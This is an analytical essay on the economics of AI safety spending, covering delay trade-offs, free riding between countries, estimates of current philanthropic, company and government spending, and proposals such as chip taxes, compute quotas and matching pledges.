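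The developers would get six weeks to work on safety, and the rest of the world would wait two and a half days. At a risk of 5%, the delay would be worthwhile in the earlier example with θ at 2 if it lowered the risk by at least about 0.001 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, where people die while waiting for a cure for ageing, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.016 points.

That is a good exchange only if the company uses the time well. When Anthropic made temporary changes to its pace in 2026, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step, but that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. He also wanted all the leading companies to slow down in ways that outsiders could predict and verify. If they all delayed by six weeks, the technology could arrive almost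 six weeks later, so the delay would have to improve safety much more than one company's delay would to be worthwhile.

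## Who would pay, and how does actual spending compare?

When one company delays a model, it bears the cost, but most of the extra safety goes to other people. Safety spending has the same problem. Jones's model leaves this out because it has a single decision-maker who pays for everything and receives all the benefit. Chevalier notes that Jones doesn't say who this payer is, and suggests that each national government could spend in proportion to its GDP. But a government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens has reason to spend less than its share, and may spend nothing.

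### Two countries, one risk

Suppose the world has two equally rich countries of the same size. The ten-year risk is 5%, and the other inputs are Jones's, except that effectiveness is measured against the two countries' combined GDP. A single government would spend 8.3% of GDP a year, because its first dollar would return $2.12. Two separate governments would each get a return of only $1.06, since half the benefit would go abroad. The break-even risk would double from 2.4% to 4.7%, and each country would spend just 0.6% of its GDP. If one country committed to spending 1.6% or more, the other would do best to spend nothing.

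The table shows total yearly spending as a share of combined GDP.

| Risk over ten years | One government | Two equal countries | One country with three quarters of the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 8.3% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |

Free riding is most harmful near the threshold. Differences in country size help, because a large country keeps more of the benefit of its own spending. In the last column, the large country pays for everything.

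If both countries agreed to spend 8.3%, each would be better off by 0.43 years of consumption than if neither spent anything. But if one broke the agreement while the other kept it, the one that broke it would gain 0.76 years and the one that kept it would lose 0.14. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in Gilson's article Jones describes AI companies as facing one too. Each company reasons that the danger will come whether or not it slows down, and that it may be safer than its rivals, so it keeps racing.

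### Governments, companies and donors

The most a payer should spend to remove one basis point of risk depends on whose losses it counts. The estimate that counts everyone's losses assumes that Americans have a quarter of the world's income and that the value of a life is proportional to income.

| Payer | Value of removing one basis point |
|---|---|
| Everyone now alive | $920 billion |
| The United States, counting only Americans | $230 billion |
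| A country of 10 million people with American incomes | $6.8 billion |
| A company worth $1 trillion, counting only its own value | $0.1 billion |

At Jones's baseline price of about $840 billion per basis point, the United States shouldn't pay alone, but the world as a whole just about should. At Shulman and Thornley's cautious price of $40 billion, the United States should pay, while the small country and the company still shouldn't.

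A company in a race has further reasons to underspend on safety. If it has a one-in-four chance of building the dangerous system first and keeps its safety methods secret, those methods lower the overall risk only a quarter as much as they would if every company used them. Moving money or computing power from capability research to safety may also reduce its chance of being first.

Publishing the methods removes part of this problem. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the hoped-for result a "Race to the Top". Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says that other companies become more interested in a responsible practice once job candidates cite it as their reason for turning those companies down. He accepts that commercial competition also works against this, and that a company has the most influence when it leads, although leading speeds up the whole field. The mechanism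 is plausible for cheap measures that attract staff or customers, but much less plausible for anything that would make a company lose its lead. After reading Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company would not pace development on its own. Amodei announced some voluntary steps the following month, but he wants legislation to bind the whole industry.

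Donors often count lives in every country, so borders don't raise their threshold for spending, but their capital limits how much they can give. A donor who has $20 billion and gives away 12% a year spends $2.4 billion, or less than 0.01% of American GDP. Donors giving at that rate would need about $2.6 trillion in capital to spend 1% of GDP a year.

### What asteroid defence implies about the value of a life

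Spending on asteroid defence gives some evidence of what governments pay when a danger crosses borders. Chevalier's generous estimate is that the United States has spent $3 billion on it since 2015, including the cost of DART, the NASA mission that changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022.

Chevalier estimates the risk that an asteroid devastates the United States at 2.4 in a million a year. More than half of this is the 1-in-700,000 chance of an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation. The rest is the 1-in-20,000 chance of a smaller "city-killer", multiplied by the roughly 2% of the Earth's surface that the United States covers. Chevalier guesses that the spending has permanently halved the risk, cutting it by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. Among 340 million people, that saves about 4,100 lives in expectation, at roughly $735,000 each, which Chevalier rounds to $0.75 million.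 At Jones's $7.5 million per life, saving that many would have justified spending about $30 billion.

One possible explanation is that people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Chevalier also suggests that people would pay a lot but can't judge very small probabilities, so they put little pressure on politicians. Asteroid defence is popular. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60% of American adults called it a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it.

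Free riding probably contributes too, because no government can limit the benefits of deflecting an asteroid, or of preventing AI from killing everyone, to its own people. The European Space Agency's Hera mission, which will inspect DART's target, cost about $398 million over several years. On Chevalier's generous estimate, Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, in line with its lower values for a statistical life. Other countries spend almost nothing. Covid was different because a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first.

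The $0.75 million figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Chevalier's calculation counts a city-killer as killing all 340 million Americans. Leaving city-killers out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million. DART also tested deflection on an asteroid of city-killer size, and a much larger one would be harder to move. If the programme has halved only the risk from city-killers, and a strike on the United States would kill a million people, it saves five American lives in ten years, at a cost of $600 million each. If the protection lasts 50 years instead of ten, the original figure falls to $0.15 million, before upkeep.

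Chevalier also assumes constant returns, so that each additional dollar buys the same amount of protection. If returns diminish, the last dollar saves fewer lives than the average dollar, and a small budget may only mean that little else was worth buying. So the calculation is reasonable evidence that governments don't automatically spend as much as the value of a statistical life (VSL) implies, but it can't show how far below that amount their spending is.

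### What people spend on AI safety

The best recent count of philanthropic money is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The 2025 figures it lists add up to about $570 million, and its 13 funders expect to give a total of about $1.85 billion in 2026, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

Both totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and some pays for work other than reducing AI risk. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million covers protection against biological and cyber attacks, as well as AI's effects on young people. Funders may also spend more or less than they plan. By mid-October, Coefficient's public database showed only $287 million in grants for 2026, though it omitted at least one grant of $160 million. Spending has still grown greatly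 since 2020. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Toby Ord's estimate that people spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk that year.

Companies' spending is harder to count. Anthropic estimates that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's total compute spending in the third quarter at close to $40 billion a year, including the cost of serving customers. At 6%, safety would get about $1.2 billion a year if half of that total went to research, and $2.4 billion if all of it did. Anthropic cautions that the share doesn't measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier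 models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

Safety staff also make up a small share of employees at four major AI companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, calls investment in safety roles a "rounding error" compared with the money for making AI more powerful. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives Olson's count as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The count uses no common definition of safety, and about 200 of the 373 work at OpenAI.

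Government money is spread across separate programmes. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million, some of it from companies and foundations. In the United States, a joint programme of two federal research agencies offers universities about $1.5 million per award. Even if governments together spent several hundred million dollars a year, the total would hardly change.

If each of the 373 people costs $1 million a year, staff add about $0.4 billion. With philanthropy and the lower figure for Anthropic's computing, the total is about $3.5 billion. If the other three companies each matched Anthropic's higher figure, the total would be about $12 billion. These totals are about 0.01% and 0.04% of American GDP, and 1% of GDP would be 26 to 90 times as much. Lashkari put AI investment at about 1% of GDP in 2025, so safety spending is perhaps 1–4% of that, and probably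 a smaller share now that investment has grown.

| Spending or loss | Share of American GDP in a year |
|---|---|
| AI safety, 2026 | 0.01–0.04% |
| Pandemic measures proposed by Shulman and Thornley | 0.1% |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo programme, in the peak year | About 0.4% |
| Climate mitigation | 0.6–1.2% |
| AI investment, 2025 | About 1% |
| Output lost in the Covid-19 pandemic | Nearly 4% |
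| Defence at the height of the Second World War | More than a third |

The climate range is also from Lashkari, who points out that climate change has more predictable trends and more concrete catastrophes. The pandemic row shows a proposed amount, not what the government spends.

### Could the field absorb 1% of GDP?

One percent of American GDP is about $310 billion a year. The Second World War shows that a rich country can redirect far more than this within a few years, but most of that money bought goods that manufacturers already knew how to make. Apollo is a better comparison because it needed new research, and its spending took about five years to reach a peak of 0.4% of GDP. But Apollo had a clear goal, which AI safety lacks. The economic loss from Covid came faster than either buildup, but people mostly gave up activity and didn't have to build anything.

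Building up safety spending would take much of a short window. If spending starts at $5 billion a year and doubles annually until it reaches the 1% rate of $310 billion, it gets there in year seven. Over ten years, society would spend about half as much as it would at 1% from the start. Over five years, it would spend a tenth as much. A constant annual budget calculated for a five-year window is therefore not feasible unless spending can grow much faster than that.

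Computing power is the easiest thing to buy in such quantities. Anthropic's spending on it has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023. If nine tenths of the $310 billion went to computing, that would be about seven times what Anthropic now spends on it. The remaining $31 billion would pay for 31,000 people at $1 million each, more than 80 times as many as Olson counted. Training that many good researchers within a few years seems very hard.

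AI agents could fill some of the gap. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues estimated, $310 billion would buy the equivalent of nearly 39 million full-time workers. If every hundred hours of that work needed one hour of human checking, it would take almost 390,000 full-time reviewers. Automated checks can greatly reduce this number. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and that people look at only about the 50 most urgent. But judging whether a safety argument is correct is harder than monitoring for bad behaviour, which is what those systems do.

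The number of grantmakers also limits spending. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of about 75 people working on AI, which works out to $13 million of planned giving per person. At that ratio, giving away $310 billion would take more than 23,000 grantmakers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million, and the head of the company that runs it said the process had caused confusion and delays. Larger grants would help, and Coefficient now offers new organisations funding that can reach $200 million or more.

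There seems to be room for somewhat more money now. One small programme gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, although reviewers had endorsed 91. That suggests good projects are going without funding, but it is little evidence that a budget a hundred times as large could be spent well. A rise to $20 or $30 billion a year within a few years looks feasible if much of it pays for computing. Spending $310 billion well would probably require AI systems to do most of the research and much of the checking.

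### How to raise the money

Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips (GPUs) and spend the revenue on safety research. If AI investment is 1% of GDP and half of it goes on chips, a 10% tax would raise about $15 billion a year, provided purchases didn't fall. That is more than all the current spending estimated above. Revenue would grow with the industry, and the companies creating the risk would pay. But raising 1% of GDP would take a 200% tax, and purchases would collapse long before the rate got that high. The tax would also fall on harmless uses of chips and could push data centres to other countries. If companies bought fewer chips, AI development would slow, which some people would welcome, but the tax would raise less.

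Regulators could instead require companies to reserve computing power for safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares, and considers whether the computing power should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research delays new capabilities and gives safety work more time, while taking it from customers doesn't change when those capabilities arrive. In Gan's baseline, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. These results depend on an assumption about how safety research affects risk. A rule for all companies would ease the prisoner's dilemma, but companies would have an incentive to relabel ordinary product work as safety.

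Voluntary funding pools have stayed small. The Alignment Project, backed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others, has £27 million, about what Anthropic alone spends on computing in eight hours. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, started a safety fund of over $10 million in 2023, but the fund now appears to be winding down.

Conditional promises may do better. The donor Jaan Tallinn pledged $10 million to a new joint fund, Lightcone Commons, on condition that others gave the same amount. In the two-country example, if each government matches the other's spending dollar for dollar, each dollar it spends buys two dollars of safety. The return on the first dollar rises from $1.06 back to $2.12, and both governments want to spend 8.3%. This works only if each government can check that the other's money is real, additional and well spent, which is difficult when much of the research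 happens inside private companies.

International agreements could cover development as well as spending. In Gilson's article, Jones suggests controlling advanced AI as countries control nuclear weapons, but doubts that this would be enough if billions of people had access to the dangerous technology. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which gives China reason to doubt American motives. Chevalier worries that if rich countries accept costly limits, countries that need growth more may take greater risks and undo some of the benefit. Asteroid defence is a more hopeful precedent, since European and American scientists are working together on Hera, but countries have no financial reason to leave an asteroid on course, whereas they can profit from developing AI.
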